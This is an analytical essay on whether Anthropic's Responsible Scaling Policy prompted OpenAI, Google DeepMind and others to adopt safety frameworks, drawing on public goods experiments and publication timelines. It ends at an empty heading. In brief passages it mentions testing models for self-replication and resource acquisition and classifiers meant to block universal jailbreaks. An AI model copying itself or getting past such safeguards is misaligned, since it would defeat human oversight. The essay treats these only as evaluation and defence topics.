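# Anthropic's "race to the top": did rival AI developers follow its example?

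## What did Anthropic claim its policy would do to its rivals?

Anthropic is the American AI company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it with colleagues who left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at the end of 2020. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of promises about what it would do before it built or released more dangerous models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others later published similar documents, known as safety frameworks. Anthropic says its example encouraged them to do so. It calls this process a "race to the top", in which one company's safer practice pushes its competitors to match it.

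Leading by example means acting first and visibly, in the hope that others will choose to do the same. If AI developers respond to this, a cautious company can make the whole industry safer by staying in the competition, but if they don't, it is mostly one more competitor.

### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic wrote the policy for extreme cases only. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company did not think Claude 2, its model at the time, posed such a risk, but it worried that some later model would and that nobody could tell in advance which one. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) asked the governments meeting in Britain that November to imagine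 a car industry in which each new model of car had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous new power.

Anthropic's policy made if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability, called a capability threshold, stated safeguards would be in place. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Claude 2 was at ASL-2, and Anthropic believed the other leading language models of 2023 were too. These models might give a weapon-maker a little useful information, but too unreliably to matter. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic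 had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

The policy's force came from a commitment to pause training or deployment until the required safeguards existed. Anthropic promised in the policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Anthropic (2023) used milder wording in the announcement that day, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". A year later, the second version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), summarized the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. This summary is stronger than the original wording, because "and/or" strictly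 allowed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment without doing both.

Rivals hardly figured in Anthropic's 2023 policy, in which the company offered to accept the burden of its restrictions whether or not anyone joined it. It reserved the right to loosen them in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, it would not use worse conduct by others as an excuse. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count the dangers of other firms' language models as part of the background risk against which it judged its own, because that would invite a "race to the bottom".

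Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities, with originating the broader framework, and thanked it for substantial advice. At the summit, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had been the first major AI company to publish such a policy. A rival could have got the idea from ARC Evals directly, which limits what Anthropic can take credit for.

### From a biology test to a safeguard

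Biological weapons were the first danger Anthropic worked out in detail. Under the 2023 policy, a model crosses the ASL-3 threshold if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not keep it under the threshold, because a thief could cheaply remove that training. Anthropic therefore undertook to judge a model by what it could do after further training costing up to 1% as much as the original training.

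Anthropic promised to test for this every three months, and also each time "effective compute" (the computing power that went into a model, adjusted upwards for improvements in method) grew fourfold. A test might start with simple multiple-choice questions and go on to harder exercises only if the model did well. Anthropic meant the tests to warn of danger while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away, so that a model could not go from safe to dangerous between two tests.

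When a test indicates that a model is close to the threshold, Anthropic puts the ASL-3 security measures in place and continues training if they are ready. If they aren't, it pauses training while staff study the model. If staff decide the test was oversensitive, Anthropic writes a better one, amends the policy and resumes training. If they decide the model really is close to the threshold, training stays paused until the measures are ready. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and senior executives consider deleting them. Before Anthropic can release a model, world-class experts must also spend many dozens of hours trying to get it to help with a weapon, and fail.

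Anthropic made the decision at each of these branches. Its board had to approve changes to the policy after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders, but no one outside the company had to agree that a test was oversensitive.

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did so as a precaution, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It added classifiers, separate programs that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and that block a narrow range of weapons-related material. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make a very large file slow to steal.

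These safeguards were also less strict than those Amodei described to governments in 2023, when he said an ASL-3 model must never produce dangerous information of this kind, even under attack by experts. By 2025 the standard was meant to limit "universal jailbreaks", methods that consistently get around the safeguards and extract long chains of weapons-related information, but not to defend against lesser jailbreaks.

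### The theory of change, and Anthropic's verdict on it

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, and took the occasion to say what it had hoped the original would achieve. Anthropic (2026) described four mechanisms:

1. **An internal forcing function.** Staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and so would build them faster.
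2. **A race to the top.** Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might harden into voluntary industry standards or inform legislation.
3. **More consensus about risks.** When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would apply its own safeguards and use the test results to persuade other companies and governments to act too.
4. **Looking to the future.** Some later safeguards, such as protection against the most capable states, would be beyond any single company. Anthropic hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help coordinate.

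Anthropic judged that the forcing function had worked, citing the ASL-3 classifiers, but that the hope for consensus had mostly failed and governments had moved slowly. Biology shows why consensus was difficult. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't good evidence that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If Anthropic itself can't say whether a model has crossed the risk threshold, it has little evidence to show a sceptical competitor.

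Anthropic wrote that the RSP "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". It noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, that some companies, which it did not name, had introduced classifiers against bioweapons, and that the principles behind such voluntary standards had helped to inform laws in California and New York and a code of practice in the European Union. This evidence of the RSP's influence rests on timing and resemblance. Anthropic quoted nobody at OpenAI or Google DeepMind on why those companies acted.

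Amodei made a stronger claim in conversation at a Council on Foreign Relations event in early 2025. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled that within a few months of the RSP "the other companies all followed suit", and said that Anthropic's conduct had often caused others to follow. He also acknowledged that Anthropic was sometimes the one influenced. The written statement from 2026 is better to test because it names two companies and qualifies the resemblance.

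People often conflate three claims. The first is that rivals adopted safety frameworks, which anyone can check against the documents and their dates. The second is that they did so because of the RSP. Dates alone can't settle this, because nobody can observe what rivals would have done if Anthropic had published nothing in September 2023. The third is that the spread of frameworks made AI safer. Establishing this would require evidence that developers acted differently because of their frameworks and that the difference lowered the risk. Each claim can be true without the next. OpenAI could have followed Anthropic closely and produced a document that changed nothing. Frameworks could also have done a lot of good even if the RSP had no part in their spread.

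The February 2026 verdict covers only adoption and its cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from that November, Amodei (2026) also makes a claim about safety. He writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that by operating in this way it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. He thinks the track record validates the strategy.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for policies of this type, Anthropic said that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt them and that this had motivated it to publish. To its credit, Anthropic did not make up this ambition afterwards, but having it does not prove that the policy had the intended effect.

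### How the influence is supposed to travel

In several interviews and essays, Amodei has described different channels through which one company's policy can influence another company. The evidence he gives varies a lot from channel to channel.

The simplest way Anthropic's policy could influence rivals is by showing that a practice is feasible. A developer that calls a safeguard too expensive has a weaker case once a competitor has shipped a product with it. Anthropic has solid evidence of feasibility because it shipped with ASL-3 safeguards, and it reports that it could do so alone and at reasonable cost. It also shared some practical details early on, such as when Amodei told other companies in his summit remarks that the policy had taken 10 to 20% of his time for three months and half of a co-founder's. There is much less evidence that rivals learned from this example. The only instance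 Anthropic offers is the unnamed companies with bioweapons classifiers.

Anthropic could also influence rivals by publishing its techniques. Amodei's standard example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In late 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said that Anthropic had funded this research for three or four years with no commercial application and published the results, and that other companies had then taken it up. In his account, some were inspired by it and some were afraid of looking less responsible than a competitor. Outsiders can check the growth of interpretability work elsewhere, but the motives are his interpretation, and researchers also take up a subject because the published results are interesting.

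Amodei says Anthropic also influences its rivals through recruiting. He writes that many candidates join because Anthropic is known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026), a report in Fortune, quotes him as saying, "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it."

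The mechanism is plausible because these companies all want the same small group of researchers, who can choose among them. But the story rests on Amodei's own testimony. In the essay he names no company, no candidate and no X. On the podcast X was interpretability, and he hasn't told the story about the RSP. He can see what a rival later publishes or whom it hires, but not what was said in its meetings. Candidates may also misstate their reasons. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice on the whole but worries that candidates cite X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how much X matters to recruits. Candidates attracted by Anthropic's shares can also say they chose it for the safety work, and according to Fore the company's stock-market flotation created hundreds of millionaires.

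On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said that when Anthropic put out an RSP, individuals at other companies pushed harder to get something similar done there. If that is right, the RSP helped people who already wanted a framework argue for one, and it may have brought forward something that was coming anyway. Those individuals could confirm the claim, but Amodei did not say who they were.

Amodei offers almost no evidence about customers and the press. The November 2026 essay covers both in one sentence, which says that a similar dynamic sometimes occurs, and gives no example of a buyer who switched supplier or a news story that shamed a competitor. Anthropic's list of company values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, describes safe systems as a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees", also without figures. Amodei says that people underestimate these effects because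 they are often implicit and decentralised. That may be true, but it would also make them easy for him to overestimate.

### What "race to the top" has meant

The meaning of "race to the top" has changed since 2023, and the change affects what would count as success. In the original announcement, Anthropic hoped for a race to the top in safety research if the leading developers first adopted the ASL system as a standard. It reasoned that a company bound by if-then commitments can't train its next model until it has solved the safety problems of that model's level, so its commercial incentive to build the model becomes an incentive to solve them.

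Six weeks later, at the British summit, Amodei described a race to the top in the frameworks themselves, with companies and countries building on each other's ideas. He presented RSPs as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. When Anthropic issued the second version in October 2024, it said its goal since the first release had been to offer an example from which others might draw inspiration. Amodei told the podcast that same autumn that Anthropic's whole theory of change was to push other players to do the right thing by setting an example. He said it would not matter who won, or even who had started the race, so long as companies were copying each other's good practices. Fortune (2025) reported him using "race to the top" in the same broad way, to mean companies competing to build safer systems instead of to release products as fast as possible.

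When Anthropic declared in February 2026 that this part of its theory had worked, it was counting the adoption of similar policies. By its September 2023 standard, adoption would have been the start of the race. Apart from the remark about classifiers, the February post has little on whether the frameworks then turned competitive pressure into safety work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as Anthropic had hoped in its first announcement.

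Amodei widened the meaning again that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he defined the race as making safety something AI companies compete on, and he applied the phrase to a new pledge to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's work. In the November sequel, he warned against taking the phrase to mean that Anthropic aims to reach safe AI before anyone else reaches unsafe AI.

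He conceded in the same passage that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. This is the main problem with the strategy for thezvi, who argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to run two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards "the top", and considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. On that view, even if rivals followed Anthropic's example perfectly, it could do more harm than good, because they would copy the speed along with the safeguards.

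## How could leading by example be told apart from other causes?

Economists study leading by example with a simple experiment, the public goods game. Each player holds some money and can either keep it or put it into a common project that pays everyone equally. In the version that Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, ran with students, four players hold 20 tokens each. Every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who gave nothing. A player who contributes *g* tokens ends the round with

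20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the contributions of all four players added together).

A player who contributes one token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The group gains, because each of the four players receives 0.4, for a total of 1.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But whatever the others do, each player earns the most by contributing nothing.

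Safety at AI companies has some of the same structure. If a frontier developer spends heavily to protect a dangerous model from theft, everyone is safer, including competitors who spent nothing. The match isn't exact, because a developer also gains privately from having safe products. AI companies also sell to the same customers, so one that slows down can lose sales to the others as well as paying for the safeguards.

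Experimenters study leadership by having one player contribute first, in view of the rest. If the leader gives all 20 tokens and nobody follows, the leader ends with 8 tokens and the others with 28 each. To end with the 20 tokens it would have had if nobody had contributed, the leader needs the three followers to give 30 between them. If they give 10 each, each follower ends with 30. A follower who then goes back to giving nothing ends with 36.

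The leader's contribution does not change these incentives, so selfish players who understand the game will ignore it. Players who follow anyway must have some other reason. They may reciprocate because they think it unfair to profit from someone else's sacrifice. The example may have changed their beliefs about what others will do or about how much the action costs. Or someone outside the game may reward them for following, as recruits and customers do in Amodei's account of Anthropic's influence.

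### What leaders achieve in the laboratory

Gächter and Renner tested this with 96 undergraduates at the University of Erfurt, in 24 groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Half the groups had a leader, whom the experimenters picked at random and never called a leader. In every round the players also guessed what the others would contribute, and earned money for accurate guesses.

Followers gave more when their leader gave more, even in the last round, when they had no future cooperation to protect. But groups with a leader contributed an average of 9.64 tokens per player, compared with 10.24 in groups without one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 60% of the time. Followers gave an average of 1.63 tokens less than their leader, and the leaders, tired of being exploited, gave less as the rounds went by. Gächter and Renner call this the "leader's curse".

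Players in the twelve groups without a leader contributed about as much as players in the groups with one, even though followers tracked their leader. Someone who had seen only the groups with leaders might well have concluded that leadership raised contributions. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it shows that seeing people follow a leader can be misleading without a comparison group.

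When a leader gave one more token, followers raised their guess of what the other followers would give by about 0.37 tokens. When the other followers had given one more token in the previous round, the guess rose by about 0.52. For any given guess, players contributed about the same amount with a leader as without one. So leaders influenced followers mostly by changing what they expected of each other, and after the first round those expectations depended more on what the other followers had given than on what the leader gave. Groups that started with low contributions tended to keep contributing little, and a leader could do little to change that later.

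Another experiment produced a result more favourable to leaders. *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003) reversed the game, so that players decided how much to invest in a project that harmed the whole group, as pollution does. Twelve groups of five played ten rounds with a leader and ten without, and the experimenters varied which came first. Followers invested 13% less in the harmful project when a leader set a good example. The leaders gained from this, but by less than their restraint had cost them.

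These leaders, however, were working for the experimenters, who had told them to set very good examples, so they could not lose heart as the Erfurt leaders could. The same two economists also ran the game with 19 other groups led by ordinary players, and reported the results in *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2011). The instructed leaders put only 3.10 of their 20 tokens into the harmful project, and their followers put in 15.38. In comparable rounds, the ordinary leaders put in 14.79 and their followers 15.53. Followers therefore behaved almost the same even though the instructed leaders set a much better example. The economists suspect that the effect of a good example levels off, and suggest that two countries going halfway would probably achieve more than one going all the way.

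The experiment also varied how much restraint cost leaders. In one treatment, leaders paid as much for restraint as everyone else did. In the other, they paid nothing, and everyone knew it. For each token a leader cut from its harmful investment, followers cut about 0.20 tokens from theirs when the leader's restraint was costly and 0.08 when it was free. This fits reciprocity, since a sacrifice gives followers more reason to respond than a free gesture does. A company that advertises how little its safeguards cost may therefore weaken rivals' motive to reciprocate, even as the low cost gives them another reason to copy the safeguards.

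Even a response of 0.20 is too small for a leader to break even. Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000) calculated in *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* that a leader in this game breaks even only if each of the four followers matches at least half of its restraint. The leader loses 0.2 for each token it holds back and gains 0.1 for each token a follower holds back. If all four followers respond at 0.20, the leader gets back 0.08 of every 0.2 it gives up.

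People who understand the incentives well may be less likely to follow a leader's example. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, gave 120 economics students an hour's lesson on a pollution game that showed why each country gains by leaving emissions cuts to others. The students then played the game in groups of five. In the groups with a leader, most leaders began close to the level of cuts that was best for everyone. Few followers did the same, and most exploited both the leader and anyone who had joined it. AI executives are probably closer to these students than to first-time players, but unlike the students, they can talk to each other, build reputations and hire each other's staff.

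### When restraint makes others do less

A leader's restraint can also make others less careful. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, analysed a case where one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires while every other country stays selfish. The extra cuts make the world cleaner, which reduces the benefit the other countries get from further cuts, so they cut less.

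Sturm and Weimann calculate these effects for their experiment. When five selfish countries decide at the same time, one cuts its emissions by 30 units and the other four by 47 each, for a total of 218. If the first of these countries comes to value a cleaner world for its own sake, it cuts 40 units and the others drop to 46 each. Its ten extra units therefore raise the total by six, to 224. If that country is selfish and moves first, it cuts only 18 units because it knows the others will partly make up for it, and the total falls from 218 to about 211. Going first therefore doesn't prove generosity, and a company that writes the first safety framework could also be setting the standard at a level that suits it.

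In Hoel's model, the leader's effort still leaves the world better off as long as the countries keep deciding separately. If they later negotiate a treaty, the early cuts can make the final result worse, because the leader has already made concessions it could have offered in exchange. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for an environmental group to push its government to act alone. But he deliberately left out the possibility that other countries would imitate the leader, so his result describes the reaction that imitation would have to outweigh.

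*Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) describes how even selfish countries could follow another's example. Suppose that cutting emissions costs about the same everywhere, and one country finds out that it is cheap. Announcing this won't convince other countries, because any country that wants others to cut has a reason to say that cutting is cheap. Making the cuts itself is more convincing, and countries that learn from this that their own costs are low will cut more. Anthropic could influence a selfish rival in the same way by shipping a product with safeguards that the rival had thought too expensive.

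Brandt warns that the country that acts alone has probably overestimated how the others will react, because it is the one with the highest estimate. If Anthropic published its RSP partly because it expected more from its example than others would have, there is the same reason to discount its own account of its influence.

Hoel's effect probably works differently among AI companies. Anthropic's safeguards don't stop anyone from misusing a rival's model, so the rival has little reason to think the problem is solved. A pause would more likely encourage rivals by leaving them customers to win. The bargaining problem applies more directly, because a company that has already promised to pause has less to offer if its competitors later negotiate limits.

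### The reflection problem

Manski (2006) observes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* that people in the same group tend to behave alike. They may influence each other, they may have been alike from the start, or they may have reacted separately to the same event. Manski calls the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and watches a person and their reflection move together can't tell from the movements which one is causing the other.

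All three explanations are plausible for frontier developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have read Anthropic's policy and decided to match it. They also build similar models and recruit from the same small group of researchers, many of whom worried about the same dangers before any company had a safety framework. Finally, a summit, a new law or an alarming test result reaches all of them at about the same time, and an observer can easily mistake the effects of such a common cause for one company following another.

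More data of the same kind would not help much. Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) showed that a researcher who sees only how people behave can't infer that a group influences its members without already knowing who belongs to which group. Even then, the chance of detecting that influence depends on how the traits that define the group are related to the traits that directly affect behaviour. For AI companies, these traits are nearly the same. Building the most capable models puts a company in Anthropic's peer group and also gives it reasons of its own to write a safety framework.

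Experimenters can separate a leader's influence from other causes by choosing leaders at random and running some groups without one. But Anthropic was not assigned its role at random, and there is no comparison AI industry in which it did not publish its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023.

There are also very few companies to study. Gächter and Renner had 96 students but treated them as 24 independent observations, because group members affect each other. Counted that way, the frontier AI industry is a single observation. Including smaller developers would add few independent observations. For example, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, but they did so together in one document.

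### Five tests

A statistical answer is therefore not possible, but the explanations still lead to different predictions. Companies that are following an example should act after the leader, without being forced, and respond to what the leader does later. If a common cause is moving them instead, they should act when it arises and ease off when it goes away, whatever the leader is doing. These differences and the experiments suggest five tests.

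**1. Do followers move later than the leader, and sooner than they otherwise would?** Publication dates show only whether a rival moved later than Anthropic, so they can do little more than rule influence out. If a rival had published a complete framework first, it could hardly have copied the RSP, unless its staff had already heard about Anthropic's plans.

The second half is much harder, because a long policy takes months to write and a company that published three months after Anthropic may have started before it. Drafts, job advertisements or public promises from before September 2023 would help, as would testimony from the people who made the decision. This evidence might show that a rival had already planned a framework and only published it sooner because of Anthropic. Anthropic would then deserve credit for the earlier date but not for the framework itself. The Erfurt groups without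 a leader still contributed about half their tokens, so people sometimes act without a leader to follow.

This test works best on the earliest followers. By the time a fifth company publishes a framework, it has four examples. The Erfurt followers paid more attention to each other than to the leader once they could see what the others had done. Anthropic might have started such a chain without directly influencing the companies at the end of it.

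**2. Do rivals move without government pressure?** Governments are the most obvious common cause, because they can make the same demand of every company at once. If a rival adopted a framework when no government was asking for one, government pressure doesn't explain the adoption. Other causes would still be possible, such as pressure from the rival's own staff or a frightening research result that everybody read.

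Failing this test does not rule out Anthropic's example as a cause, because pressure and example can work together. A government can ask for a policy, and developers can use Anthropic's as a model. Anthropic may also have influenced the government, since Amodei presented RSPs to officials as a prototype for regulation. If a government then required such policies of every developer, Anthropic would still have had influence, but it would no longer be leading by example, because that requires the others to be free to refuse.

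**3. Do they copy the burdensome parts?** A company that wants a reputation for having a safety framework will copy what outsiders can see and leave out what would slow it down. If it is instead reciprocating a sacrifice, or has come to believe the safeguards are necessary, it has a reason to accept the burdensome parts too. In Anthropic's original policy, these included the pause commitment and the security measures for ASL-3 models.

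If a rival adopted a burdensome commitment after Anthropic did, that is good evidence that the rival was serious, but weaker evidence of where it got the idea. Two careful companies might independently conclude that a dangerous model needs strong security. Arbitrary details are better evidence of a source, just as a shared mistake helps a teacher detect copying. Anthropic's rule that it would test again after each fourfold increase in effective compute is one such detail, since threefold or fivefold would have worked about as well. A rival that used the same figure probably took it from Anthropic or from a common source such as ARC Evals, but using it would require very little sacrifice. The evidence that a company copied Anthropic and the evidence that it made a sacrifice may therefore come from different parts of the same document.

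A rival that copied neither could still have learned from the RSP. It might have studied the policy, disagreed with it and written something stricter.

**4. Do they bear costs?** In the public goods game, players give up money when they contribute. A company that publishes a safety framework is more like a player announcing how many tokens they will give in a later round. The company contributes when it delays a profitable model, limits who can use it or spends money on security that its customers won't notice.

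Outsiders often can't tell why a company delayed a product or added a safeguard. A company may say it delayed a product for safety when the product doesn't work yet. It may use classifiers to block weapons-related requests because it wants to protect the public, avoid lawsuits, or both. The best evidence would come from cases in which a company gave up something valuable, said at the time that its framework required this, and had no other good reason to do it.

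Even a clear case of a company making a sacrifice to follow its safety framework would be weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. It would show that the framework changed the company's behavior, which matters for whether the spread of frameworks made AI safer, but the company could have taken the idea from someone other than Anthropic. The absence of such cases is also ambiguous, because a company whose models have never reached a capability threshold has not yet had to make that sacrifice.

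**5. Do rivals' promises weaken when the leader's do?** If rivals kept their promises only to match Anthropic's, they should loosen them after Anthropic loosens its own. This is the closest thing to an experiment in the industry's history, because it removes the supposed cause and leaves the other possible causes in place. Timing matters here too, as do the reasons rivals give.

In practice, other conditions change too. Fiercer competition or a friendlier government could lead every company to relax its policies at once, and Anthropic might only be the first to say so. Followers can also influence the leader. In the pollution game with ordinary players as leaders, the leaders typically began by setting very good examples and then moved towards what their followers were doing, even when restraint cost them nothing. If a leader loosened its policy because its rivals never matched it, and those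 rivals then loosened theirs, the sequence of events would be the same as if the rivals had copied the leader.

Anthropic could still have influenced rivals that stayed strict after it relaxed. They might now be watching each other, or have built the safeguards into their products, or be subject to laws that made a voluntary practice mandatory. Van der Heijden and Moxnes found in their experiment that the effect of having a leader faded over time, so they recommend locking in each stage of progress with a treaty. Rivals that stayed strict would show that they no longer needed Anthropic's example, which would be better for AI safety than if they had relaxed too.

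## In what order did the frameworks appear, and what does the order show?

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, the first of its kind from a major AI developer. OpenAI came next, on 18 December, with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (Axios, 2023) reported that the 27-page document explained how OpenAI would score a model's risks from low to critical and when it would hold a model back. Google DeepMind announced its equivalent on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists twelve companies with such policies as of December 2025.

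| Company | Framework | First published | Time after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) | 18 December 2023 | 90 days |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 241 days |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | by December 2025 | at most 27 months |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | by December 2025 | at most 27 months |
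| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | by December 2025 | at most 27 months |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | by December 2025 | at most 27 months |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | by December 2025 | at most 27 months |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | by December 2025 | at most 27 months |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | by December 2025 | at most 27 months |
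| xAI | Risk Management Framework | by December 2025 | at most 27 months |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | by December 2025 | at most 27 months |

METR's list does not date the last nine frameworks, which came after Google DeepMind's. Even with dates, they would be weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because the companies published them after the Seoul commitments and had several examples to learn from.

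Anthropic described both intervals as "within a few months", which fits OpenAI's 90 days but is a stretch for Google DeepMind's almost eight months. Amodei's looser version, about "the other companies" in general, is wrong, because only these two had published a framework by the eight-month mark.

The exaggeration about Google DeepMind is small, but it matters because a company that responds to a rival within weeks has had few other events to react to. Google DeepMind published eight months after Anthropic. In that time Britain held an international summit on AI safety and OpenAI issued its own framework, and Google DeepMind could also have been reacting to those.

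### Where the idea came from

Anthropic acknowledged at the British summit that the idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, which then included ARC Evals (now METR). In the RSP, Anthropic described its commitments as in the spirit of emerging government policy and of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing.

ARC Evals explained its idea publicly in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic launched its framework. It wanted each developer to say which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, which protections it was relying on, and how it would test for danger early enough to act. The developer should also say whether it was prepared to pause if its protections fell behind, and how outsiders could tell that it was keeping its word. ARC Evals supplied sample language for every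 part, so companies could start from a template.

One of its examples was a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that users could not get this help and that nobody could steal the model. It would not deploy the model, even to its own staff, unless it could prevent this misuse. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the model as well as it could and build no more models like it until its security improved. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules follow much the same logic.

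ARC Evals also worried that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. It therefore suggested letting a developer keep scaling if the developer thought the danger from others was unacceptable and had exhausted every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. From the beginning, then, the idea included a competitor clause, which lets a developer change its safeguards because of what rivals do.

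It is unclear which developers ARC Evals had approached before September 2023. It wrote that it had been consulting "several parties", and in a footnote it pointed to discussions of responsible scaling by Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, but by no other developer. If ARC Evals had already put the same proposal to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic was the quickest of several companies to accept it. If it had worked only with Anthropic, the others probably first encountered the idea as a competitor's finished policy.

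ARC Evals had the opportunity to talk to OpenAI. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave the Alignment Research Center early access to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The testers found that early versions were bad at this. The two organisations therefore had a working relationship at least six months before the RSP, although a contract to test a model doesn't show that ARC Evals proposed changes to OpenAI's policy.

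Anthropic had closer ties to ARC. Christiano, whom ARC Evals credited with much of the intellectual content and design of RSPs, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It would not be surprising if that connection led Anthropic to adopt his idea first.

### What OpenAI already had

OpenAI also had a process for reviewing releases before September 2023. In a submission to the British summit dated 26 October 2023, OpenAI (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. OpenAI acknowledged that the Board had some of the features discussed in connection with responsible scaling policies, such as a focus on the most capable systems and a strong emphasis on adversarial testing. However, the Board only decided about releases and did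 not consider whether a model should be trained in the first place.

OpenAI also did not need Anthropic's example to identify most of the dangers in its framework. Before releasing GPT-4, it had outside experts test whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and whether it could replicate itself. The December 2023 framework tracks four categories of risk. Three cover these same dangers, and the fourth, persuasion, is new. In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading developers had also made voluntary safety commitments, which the White House announced and which included testing for self-replication.

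OpenAI had not yet published a document that tied particular capabilities to particular safeguards and specified when it would stop development, but it promised one in October. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced a team called Preparedness, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry, to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". By the time of the summit submission, 37 days after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI had a team, a leader and an outline of the policy.

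That short interval is consistent with both accounts. If OpenAI's managers read the RSP in September and decided they needed one too, five weeks was enough time to set up a team and describe what it would write. But five weeks is rather short for a large company to do this from scratch, so it is plausible that the work had begun earlier. No draft or internal plan from before 19 September has come to light.

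OpenAI did have RSPs in mind while it worked on its policy. In the summit submission, it explained that it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can grow dramatically without much growth in scale, for example through better algorithms. Companies seldom explain why they rejected a name unless they expect readers to make the comparison. The date of this passage is a little uncertain because an archived copy of the submission calls the policy the Preparedness Framework, whereas the announcement of the team still called it the Risk-Informed Development Policy. OpenAI may therefore have edited the text later.

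Outsiders made the comparison immediately. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented the December document as OpenAI's responsible scaling policy, "though they don't call it that", and recommended reading it alongside Anthropic's policy and METR's list of key components.

### What the people involved have said

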